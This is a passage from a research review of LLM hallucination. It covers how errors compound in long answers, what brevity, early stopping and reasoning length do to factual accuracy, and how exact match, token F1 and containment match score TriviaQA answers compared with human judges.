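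Amit and colleagues tested a much larger intervention in their DNA task, in which a model replaces each letter with its partner. The task suits this because changing one letter of the answer does not change what the other letters should be. They took a model's answer up to a certain point, replaced some correct letters with wrong ones or some wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They compared the result with the unedited answer for the same model, sequence and position, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. They analysed about 51,000 trials, including the unedited ones.

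The models were much more likely to get the next letter right when the earlier letters were right. On average, changing the share of correct earlier letters by 10 points changed the chance of a correct next letter by about 4 points. Errors anywhere in the answer mattered, and the share of correct letters in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten. Across the range of edits, adding errors lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 12.

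Length made a separate difference. After adjustment for earlier errors, an early drop in accuracy of 43 points remained. This effect is large, though Amit and colleagues describe it as bounded because it soon stops growing. According to their fitted curves, a model that has made no errors so far gets the next letter right 92% of the time at the start of an answer and only about 23% of the time at the longest lengths. The evidence that length causes the drop is weaker than the evidence for earlier errors, because they edited the letters but did not assign length at random.

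The DNA task may exaggerate both effects because, unlike writing a biography, it requires the model to keep its place in a long string of only four letters. This gets harder as the string grows. If the model finds its place partly by matching its recent output to the original sequence, wrong letters would also make it lose its place more often.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in a task that also requires no outside knowledge. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so an early mistake did not automatically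 make every later turn count as wrong.

By turn 100, accuracy had fallen below its starting level even when the history contained no errors. It fell further as Sinha and colleagues added more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. But models that reasoned before answering, as many current systems do, were not affected by earlier mistakes. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning models were less accurate after making more errors, but they used unedited answers, in which a hard problem can cause both early and late errors.

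### Why biographies and DNA sequences give different results

The results of Zhao and colleagues and of Amit and colleagues can both be right because they involve different tasks. Translating DNA letters takes the same four simple rules throughout, so any decline in accuracy must come from something other than running out of knowledge, such as earlier errors or length. When writing a biography, a model does run short of familiar facts, and most of its claims do not depend on earlier ones.

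The experiments also differed in how much they changed. Near the end of a biography with about 60 claims, one planted error lowers the share of claims so far that are true by less than two points. If biographies were as sensitive to errors as DNA sequences, this would lower the accuracy of the next claim by less than one point, which would be easy to miss.

The size of the intervention doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. When GPT-4o wrote the second sentence of a biography, the only text before it was the first sentence, whose precision had fallen by 14 points. At the rate Amit and colleagues measured, that drop should have made the second sentence about 6 points less accurate, but its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. So GPT-4o's biographies seem less sensitive to earlier errors, at least to errors such as a wrong date of birth. A fairer comparison, which neither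 study made, would falsify half of the claims in the first 200 words of a biography and then measure the accuracy of the remaining text.

### Streaks of right and wrong answers

In SLAQ, models answer five questions about a topic in one long response. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models got the next answer right 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row. They interpret this as evidence that errors lead to more errors and correct answers lead to more correct answers.

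Streaks can also appear when no answer influences another. Suppose a model knows half of the topics fairly well and gets each fact about them right 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time on the other half. Within a topic, every answer is independent of the others. A run of correct answers still predicts another correct answer, because the topic is then more likely to be one the model knows well. The table compares this imaginary model with the SLAQ results.

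| Answers just before | Next answer right in SLAQ | Next answer right in the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four right in a row | 57% | 59% |
| One right | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | About 25% |

The table's rows for one answer include all cases, regardless of what came before that answer. The match is close even though the imaginary model contains no snowballing. SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics, so differences in difficulty this large are plausible. The SLAQ models may still have snowballed to some extent, but the streaks are not evidence of it.

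*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes a stronger case that errors spread in factual writing. In long answers by the Qwen3 family of open models, a claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. To allow for differences in difficulty, Chakrabarti repeated the analysis on only the answers that contained both true and false claims. This only partly solves the problem, because that group includes answers with 10% false claims and answers with 90%. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each claim with the average for its own biography.

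Chakrabarti also tried to change the outcome. A stronger model ran alongside the one writing the answer and assigned its own probabilities to each possible next token. For each token, we can measure the disagreement between the two models as

δ = log(probability from the writing model) − log(probability from the stronger model)

The average of δ, weighted by the writing model's probabilities, measures how much the two models disagree overall, and the variance of δ measures how unevenly that disagreement is spread across the possible tokens. Once an answer contained a false claim, Chakrabarti adjusted the writing model's probabilities to reduce this variance without changing the average. This made tokens with unusually large or small disagreement less likely.

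Chakrabarti's adjustment reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. Applying it only between the end of a false claim and the start of the next claim still prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. The answers stayed about the same length, so the models did not improve by writing less.

The effects are large, but they do not prove that the first false claim caused the later ones. The intervention left that claim in the text and used information from a stronger model to change how the model chose its later words. The results show that many of the later errors were avoidable. To test whether the first error caused them, Chakrabarti would have had to correct it and let the model continue unaided. The labels also came from a Claude model with web search, and Chakrabarti did not check them against human judgements.

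The paper's title refers to the finding that errors increase more steeply during an answer in larger models. This finding compares relative increases, which puts large models at a disadvantage. In biographies from the smallest Qwen3 model, about 97% of claims were false at the start, so the rate could hardly rise. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 230%, from about 14% to roughly 45%, which was still far below the smallest model's starting rate.

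### Invented objects in descriptions of photographs

Models that describe images also tend to invent more objects towards the end of a description. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length itself does not cause this. They tested three models on 500 photographs and measured how far into each description the invented objects appeared. In one experiment, they cropped the photographs to the central third. In another, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details.

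Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. When Zheng and colleagues added more description to the prompt, the objects appeared earlier still. They attribute this to the model's reliance on context, which includes the image, the prompt and its own earlier text. In their account, a model is biased toward avoiding repetition and giving a complete description, so it starts guessing when it has nothing new to report.

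This account closely resembles the exhausted knowledge account, except that the model runs out of visible objects to describe instead of familiar facts. A cropped photograph contains fewer objects, and a detailed prompt has already mentioned some of them. The cropping experiment is especially helpful because it adds no text, so a longer preceding text cannot explain why errors came sooner.

Models also often invented the same objects under different prompts. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each photograph, only about 30% of the invented objects they counted appeared in just one of the five descriptions. Models seem to guess what a given kind of scene usually contains, because an accidental early error would be less likely to produce the same objects each time.

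### The argument that errors compound exponentially

A popular argument holds that long answers are bound to go wrong because language models write one token at a time. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. On a seminar slide that PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes, LeCun supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

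*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that an error rate of 1% per token halves the chance of a fully correct answer about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, the chance halves about every 700 tokens.

This is the same arithmetic that gives the chance of at least one false claim, with tokens in place of claims. According to the slide, the formula assumes independent errors. If *e* is also constant, the last token is as likely to be correct as the first, so the formula does not explain why later claims are more often false.

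The formula can also make useful answers look unreliable. If a biography has 100 claims and each has an independent 9.5% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 20,000. But on average, more than 90 of the claims would be true. Exponential decay matters more for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where one mistake can ruin the result.

Miranda points out that the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The DNA and running-total experiments show that this assumption can fail, with each error raising the risk of more.

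An answer that goes off track can later recover, and Miranda proposes an alternative model that allows for this. If an answer on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an answer off track has a 10% chance of returning, the share of answers off track would rise at first and then level off at about 9%. Without any recovery, it would approach 100%. Miranda proposes testing this model on systems that check their own work with a separate program, such as one that verifies each step of a proof, but reports no results.

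Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that a small improvement in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p* and cannot correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 to 693. In their running-total task, GPT-5 with reasoning could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

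Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. They cite research suggesting that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. They call these key tokens and include factual claims and logical connections among them. Most other tokens follow from grammar and the nearby words. If *k* of an answer's *n* tokens are key, they estimate that

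*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *e*_key is the error rate for key tokens and *e*_non is the much lower rate for the others. If every token has a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of being fully correct. If only 90 of those tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong, the chance is about 40%.

The decay is still exponential if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that this number grows more slowly than the length and may eventually stop growing, but they have not fitted their model to data. Their suggestion is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, where the important decisions come early, but much less plausible for a long biography, where nearly every new claim adds a name, date or place that the model can get wrong.

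## What happens when models are told to be brief, stopped early or made to reason longer

GPT-4o wrote more accurate biographies when asked for fewer words, so asking for short answers seems to reduce hallucination. Short answers also leave out true and useful material, which may include the correction if the question is based on a mistake.

### Short answers to misleading questions

Giskard, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, found that instructions to be concise made many models more likely to repeat false stories. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical articles and similar material. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. One model answered Italy and described a nonexistent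 confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

About half of the prompts told the model to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer presented the satirical story as fact. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be concise. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided presenting the false stories as fact 84% of the time with neutral instructions and 64% with concise ones, so its failure rate more than doubled. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74% to 63%.

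Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 judgements of each kind by hand and found three mistakes in each group. A sample this small could miss a bias of several points, but probably not a bias of 20 points.

Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, helped fund the research. But the prompts and code are public, so others can repeat the comparison. The comparison covers only prompts built on satire, which is a more important limit. A model passed if it avoided the satirical story, even if it gave some other wrong answer. The result therefore doesn't show that short answers to ordinary questions are less accurate.

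Giskard's second round of tests included newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were better at rejecting false claims put to them directly, but no better when a question merely assumed something false. Berenstein does not report a new comparison of concise and neutral instructions.

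### Is there too little room for a correction?

Giskard's explanation, in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), is that a good rebuttal takes space, so a model told to be concise must choose between a short false answer and an unhelpful refusal. For example, when asked "Briefly tell me why Japan won WWII", a model can accept the premise and give a reason in one sentence, while a full correction would say that Japan lost and perhaps explain how. But "Japan lost the war" takes only four words, so lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

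In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how different instructions affect newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 300 requests with a false premise, such as one for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008 (the car launched in 2012). They then added one kind of instruction at a time. The table shows their results, averaged over six models.

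| Added to the request | Premise accepted as fact | Premise accepted with some hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| A request to be brief | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| A length limit | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| A hint to do only what the user asked | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| All of these, plus background, format and style | 34.4% | 2.1% |

The models corrected nearly all of the premises when the request contained nothing else, so they usually had the knowledge they needed. A length limit made them accept more premises outright, partly by dropping hedges and partly by dropping corrections. The effect varied between models. With a length limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted none of the premises as fact and Qwen3.5 accepted 0.7%, so a short answer can include a correction.

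Chen and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 3,000 words on four models, always with the hint to do only what the user asked. On average, the models accepted 27% of the premises as fact with a 50-word limit, 28% with a 3,000-word limit and 17% with no limit. If lack of space were the main problem, the 3,000-word limit should have done little harm. This held only for GPT-5.1, which did about as well with that limit as with none, while the other three models did worse. Models may treat a stated length as a sign that the user wants a finished text rather than a discussion of the question. However, Chen and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which is too few for 3,000 words, and the cap could have cut off corrections near the end.

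Models also differ in how closely they follow a request for brevity. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. If such an instruction seems not to harm a model's answers, that may be because it barely shortened them.

### Stopping before the false claims begin

With a biography, the aim is usually to remove false claims rather than to correct the user. Spataru and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 70B would write more accurate biographies if it stopped earlier. Their ideal stopping point was the split used in the drift score, which separates the mostly true first part of an answer from the mostly false part that follows. Finding this point requires knowing which claims are true, so it serves only as a benchmark for methods that work without that knowledge.

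One practical method ends the text as soon as the end marker is among the model's five most probable next tokens. Another has the model write three more biographies of the same person and checks how well each sentence of the original agrees with them, since invented details tend to vary between versions. It ends the text when disagreement is more than 50% higher than in the first sentence.

Spataru and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the model wrote five versions of every sentence and a program kept the one that agreed best with the other biographies. In the table, the numbers of true and false claims are calculated from the average number of claims and their precision, and the costs are approximate.

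| Method | Claims per biography | Factual precision | True claims | False claims | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 43.9 | 44.6% | 19.6 | 24.3 | 1× |
| Stop at the ideal point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 8.2 | 1.8 | Not usable |
| Stop when the end marker is likely | 14.5 | 58.0% | 8.4 | 6.1 | 0.5× |
| Stop when agreement falls | 13.4 | 67.6% | 9.1 | 4.3 | 8× |
| Resample every sentence | 40.2 | 53.3% | 21.4 | 18.8 | 40× |
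| Resample, and stop when agreement falls | 17.1 | 67.2% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 19× |

Even the ideal stopping point kept only 42% of the true claims. Stopping early cannot remove a false claim near the start or keep a true one near the end. Checking agreement to decide when to stop worked better than stopping when an end marker became likely, but took about 16 times as much computation. Resampling without stopping was the only method that removed false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones, because it replaced doubtful sentences instead of cutting everything after them.

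Outside biographies, resampling also worked better than stopping at a likely end marker. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, resampling improved all four automatic measures of agreement with the real article, while stopping improved two and worsened two.

Stopping early removes more true claims for each false one when the model is more accurate. At the ideal stopping point, Llama 2 lost about 22 false claims and 11 true ones. For GPT-4o, assuming a 100-word biography has 20 claims, going from 500 words to 100 would remove about 8 false claims and 72 true ones. That makes sense only if a false claim does more harm than eight or nine true claims do good, which might be the case in medical advice but probably isn't in a general biography.

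Spataru and colleagues had less success when they let Llama 2 query a separate question-answering model while writing. With one question allowed, precision stayed at about 44%. Allowing more questions raised precision to 54%, but 54 of the 500 biographies then contained no facts. Llama 2 generated unnecessary questions and handled the other model's wrong answers poorly.

### Reasoning before the answer

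Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before giving a one-word answer. Reasoning length and answer length can affect accuracy differently. A longer answer adds claims that the reader may rely on, while longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recall a fact or reach a wrong conclusion.

Some reasoning often helps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored but cannot produce directly from facts it has not stored. In models built to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not produce directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored. Each question asked for a single fact and required no working out, so reasoning seems to have helped the models recall facts they had already learned.

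Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also made some correct answers wrong. One cause may be that models recall false facts while reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares repeated attempts at the same question, which controls for difficulty, and concludes that attempts with a hallucinated fact in the reasoning are more likely to end in a wrong answer.

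*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where the useful steps differ from those that help with recall.

### Does more reasoning help further?

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three researchers also worked on the GPT-4o length experiment. The models answered three sets of factual questions without access to search. The researchers adjusted the reasoning effort setting or reasoning token budget in models that had one. For the Qwen3 models and the distilled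 versions of DeepSeek's R1, they instead added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning.

Most of the models were told to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A judge model marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It disagreed with human annotators on only 2 of 300 responses.

More reasoning rarely made the models much more accurate. Accuracy barely changed when o4-mini reasoned more than eight times as long. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The Gemini models improved when their reasoning budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets often cut off their reasoning.

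Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The share fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1.

These changes came mainly from how often the models tried to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained 93% of the time instead of finding the right one. Zhao and colleagues write the relationship as

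share of questions answered wrongly = share answered × share of those answers that are wrong

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60 and get 22 right, its accuracy over all 100 questions rises by two points, but its wrong answers rise from 20 to 38.

The researchers also argue that long reasoning makes models more confident in early guesses. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the year, inventing support along the way. On SimpleQA, its eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The SimpleQA finding is weaker than it looks because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort. At that length, 17% is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the low-effort reasoning, so the wrong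 answers probably appeared later when counted in tokens.

### What reasoning can and cannot add

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect limited gains. A model that reasons without outside sources can use only the question and what it learned in training. For a fact with *m* equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one satisfies

*P*(failure) ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

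Here *I* measures how much information the trained model contains about the correct answer. Abstentions count as failures. If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, *I* is zero and there are 365 possible dates, so it must fail at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. (A random guess would fail far more often, so this is a loose limit.)

This is consistent with the evidence that reasoning helps recall. The limit depends on everything the model has stored, while a quick answer may use only part of it. Reasoning can help the model retrieve the rest, but after that, more reasoning adds nothing new.

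More reasoning helps when the model has a search tool, because the model can then gather new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that require finding obscure facts. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, almost 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

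Results on other kinds of hallucination are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that do not exist and finds that reasoning models hallucinate more often than other models. But gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, so the amount of reasoning cannot be the only cause. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests claims about a world described in the prompt. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about what it could observe (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more about what would happen next (25.2%, up from 20.1%).

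Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models also differ in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that some training methods increase hallucination, while a fuller combination of them reduces it. Yu, Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources on this question in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) and found no comparison under matched conditions that established that a specific change improved reasoning but made a model less factual.

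### Which kind of brevity helps

Brevity helps when a model leaves out claims it is likely to get wrong, for example by dropping a doubtful date from a biography or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. It does harm when the model leaves out a correction or a warning that it is unsure.

Two answers of the same length can differ in whether they accept a false premise. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave four models a 50-word limit in every condition. With the limit alone, the models accepted 17% of the false premises as fact. When the request also told them to state everything as fact, without caveats or hedging, they accepted 79%.

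Users could ask a model to omit uncertain details but keep any corrections, although an instruction may not be enough. Chen and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to look for factual errors before doing the task, and tested it on 134 false premises that it had corrected when each appeared alone but accepted as part of a longer request. With the instruction, it corrected only about 20% of them.

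## How exact match scores TriviaQA answers, and what it misses

Testing a model for hallucinations with short questions that have gold answers takes less work than checking long answers claim by claim. TriviaQA is a popular set of such questions. Exact match, one of its two original scores, counts a reply as right only if it is identical to a gold answer after simple clean-up, so it rejects many correct answers from models that reply in full sentences. Looser matching fixes much of this problem but still checks only one fact per answer.

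### A quiz collection turned into a benchmark

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions, which average 14 words and often contain several clues. Joshi and colleagues designed the benchmark to test reading comprehension, so each question came with about six documents in which a system had to find the answer. Researchers now often give a language model the question alone, which tests what it learned in training.

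In a sample of 200 questions, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, such as the names of people and places. For these, Joshi and colleagues accept any alternative name, or alias, that Wikipedia lists for the article. The other 7% were numbers and ordinary phrases, which have only one gold answer each.

Exact match suited the systems of 2017, many of which copied a short phrase from a document. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of their best system's answers that were scored as wrong. Only three were valid answers missing from the list of accepted answers, and another three were marked wrong because the gold answer was mistaken. Twelve more were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

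### Three ways to compare an answer with the gold answer

TensorFlow (2024), an open-source machine-learning project, distributes a version of the official TriviaQA scoring script. To calculate exact match, the script does the following:

1. It changes the answer to lower case.
2. It replaces punctuation marks with spaces.
3. It deletes "a", "an", "the" and any extra spaces.
4. It compares the result with every accepted alias, after the same clean-up, and gives 1 point if any of them is identical and 0 otherwise.

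The clean-up removes only superficial differences. It turns "J.R.R. Tolkien" into "j r r tolkien" but "JRR Tolkien" into "jrr tolkien", so the two match only if the list of aliases covers both spellings.

The script also calculates token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. (The tokens here are whole words.) Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

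F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the gold answer)

If a gold answer has several aliases, the script keeps the highest F1. Containment match, which is not part of the script, is looser than exact match and counts an answer as right if it contains a gold answer.

One question in Hugging Face's copy of TriviaQA asks which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930. The gold answer is "Sinclair Lewis". The table shows how the three methods would score some possible replies.

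| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair Lewis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It was Sinclair Lewis, the author of Babbitt | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Sinclair Lewis, who was born in Chicago | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Not Sinclair Lewis but Upton Sinclair | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Upton Sinclair | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ernest Hemingway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reply is correct but fails exact match. After the clean-up it has seven words, two of which match the gold answer, so its F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. The wrong answer "Upton Sinclair" gets a higher F1 because it is short and shares a word with the gold answer. Each extra word lowers a correct reply's F1, so a 38-word reply that includes the full name would score only 0.10. This matters when researchers use overlap scores to decide which answers a hallucination detector should have flagged.

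Changing the F1 threshold would not solve the problem, because a correct answer and an insufficiently precise one can have the same F1. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compares "Joseph Biden" with the gold answer "Joe Biden", and "2021" with the gold answer "Jan 20, 2021". Both pairs have an F1 of 0.5, but under rules adapted from quiz competitions, the name is correct and the date is not precise enough. Even so, of the 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that *PEDANTS* lists as training question-answering systems, 12 used exact match or F1.

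Containment match accepts the correct sentence about *Babbitt*, but it also accepts the reply that denies the right answer and the one that gives a false birthplace for Lewis, who was born in Sauk Centre, Minnesota. If the program looks for any matching string of characters, it also accepts the wrong answer "14" when the gold answer is "4".

All three methods give "I don't know" the same score as the wrong answer "Ernest Hemingway", which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. We also cannot find a hallucination rate by subtracting accuracy from 100%, because the remainder includes false answers, abstentions and correct answers that the program marked wrong.

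### When models began to answer in sentences

Exact match became much less reliable when used on general-purpose language models. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, using a search engine if necessary. They disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third person settled those cases.

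The table shows four of the systems. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, while EMDR² and DPR are older systems that retrieve passages from Wikipedia.

| System | Exact match | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, given only the question | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, also given 64 sample questions and answers | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |
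| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |

InstructGPT without examples scored far lower than the other 11 systems on exact match, but human judges rated it about as good as the best retrieval systems. InstructGPT with examples rose from eleventh place on exact match to first place with the human judges, although its lead over the next-best systems was only about eight questions and could be due to chance.

The examples raised InstructGPT's exact match score by 21 points, but its accuracy as judged by people rose by only 4. Most of the gain in exact match therefore came from giving answers in the expected form. A researcher who looked only at exact match might have mistaken that gain for a large increase in knowledge.

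Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how exact match and human judges ranked the systems. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Exact match had a τ of 0.23, which means it agreed with the human judges on only about 61% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Token F1 did slightly better, with a τ of 0.37.

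Kamalloo and colleagues also classified the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected:

- About 50% had the same meaning as the gold answer but different wording.
- About 21% answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly.
- About 15% were more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960".
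- About 14% involved ambiguous questions or incorrect gold answers.

Only 10% of the 493 answers were explanatory sentences containing the gold answer, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Containment match would accept these and some others that added only a word or two, but it would still reject many correct answers. The share of explanatory sentences was probably higher for InstructGPT, since the 493 include answers from ten retrieval systems that usually gave short phrases.

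More flexible gold answers also help only up to a point. On another set of 444 questions, the gold answers were patterns that could match several wordings, but matching against them still underestimated the systems' accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

### Containment match on TriviaQA

TriviaQA has better lists of aliases than many benchmarks, so string matching should work better there. Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) by judging five systems' answers to 1,938 TriviaQA questions. They called the resulting dataset EVOUNA. Most of the answers date from April 2023.

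| System | Human judgement | String matching | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 90.2% | 82.1% | 8.1 |
| Bing Chat | 89.6% | 81.6% | 8.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 76.7% | 7.8 |
| DPR + FiD | 81.5% | 73.5% | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 |

For these scores, Wang and colleagues used strict exact match only for DPR + FiD, a retrieval system that gives short answers. They used containment match for the four language models because the models' answers were too long for exact match. Strict exact match would have given those models lower scores, possibly much lower.

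Human judges found that ChatGPT-4 failed to answer 9.8% of the questions correctly. Under containment match, the figure was 17.9%, so a gap of eight points in accuracy almost doubles the apparent error rate.

Wang and colleagues also report how often containment match accepted correct and incorrect answers, so we can work out where the difference comes from. Out of every 1,000 answers by ChatGPT-4, about 902 were correct. Containment match accepted about 817 of these and rejected the other 85, while accepting about 4 of the 98 incorrect answers. It therefore rejected about 179 answers, and treating them all as hallucinations would have mislabeled the nearly half that were correct.

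Most matching errors for the other systems were also false rejections. For each system, the judges marked as correct at least 98.7% of the answers that string matching accepted. String matching can accept a wrong reply that mentions the right answer, such as "Not Sinclair Lewis but Upton Sinclair", but such replies seem to have been rare.

Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching ranks the systems differently than people do. Their results support this for Natural Questions, where DPR + FiD moves ahead of ChatGPT-3.5. That change in order may be partly because they scored the two systems by different rules. But on TriviaQA, the order is the same under both methods, as the table above shows.

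### When string matching works well enough

The best argument for string matching also comes from the EVOUNA results, where it agreed with the human judges on 90% to 92% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 80% to 90% on Natural Questions. TriviaQA's aliases probably explain part of the difference, although the questions differ in other ways too. String matching is also fast and free, and it always gives the same score for the same answers.

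Agreement of 90% is less impressive when most answers are correct, because two judges who both accept most answers will often agree by chance. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People accepted 90.2% of ChatGPT-4's answers and containment match accepted 82.1%, an average of about 86%. Two judges who each accepted 86% of the answers at random would agree about 76% of the time. People and containment match agreed 91.1% of the time, so π is about 0.63, well below the 1 that perfect agreement would give.

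Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost the same value, 0.64, with different models. They had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions and compared several grading methods with human judgements. People agreed with the majority verdict of three human judges 98.5% of the time. Agreement between strict exact match and human judgement was 26 points lower, even though the prompts included five sample answers and, for the chat models, an instruction to be succinct.

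Containment match scored most models differently than human graders did, but it ranked the nine models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). Thakur and colleagues compare this kind of grader to a strict teacher who gives everyone lower marks but still ranks the students correctly. Containment match can therefore be reasonable for comparing models on TriviaQA when they differ clearly in accuracy and answer in a similar style, but it is a poor way to estimate how often any one model is wrong.

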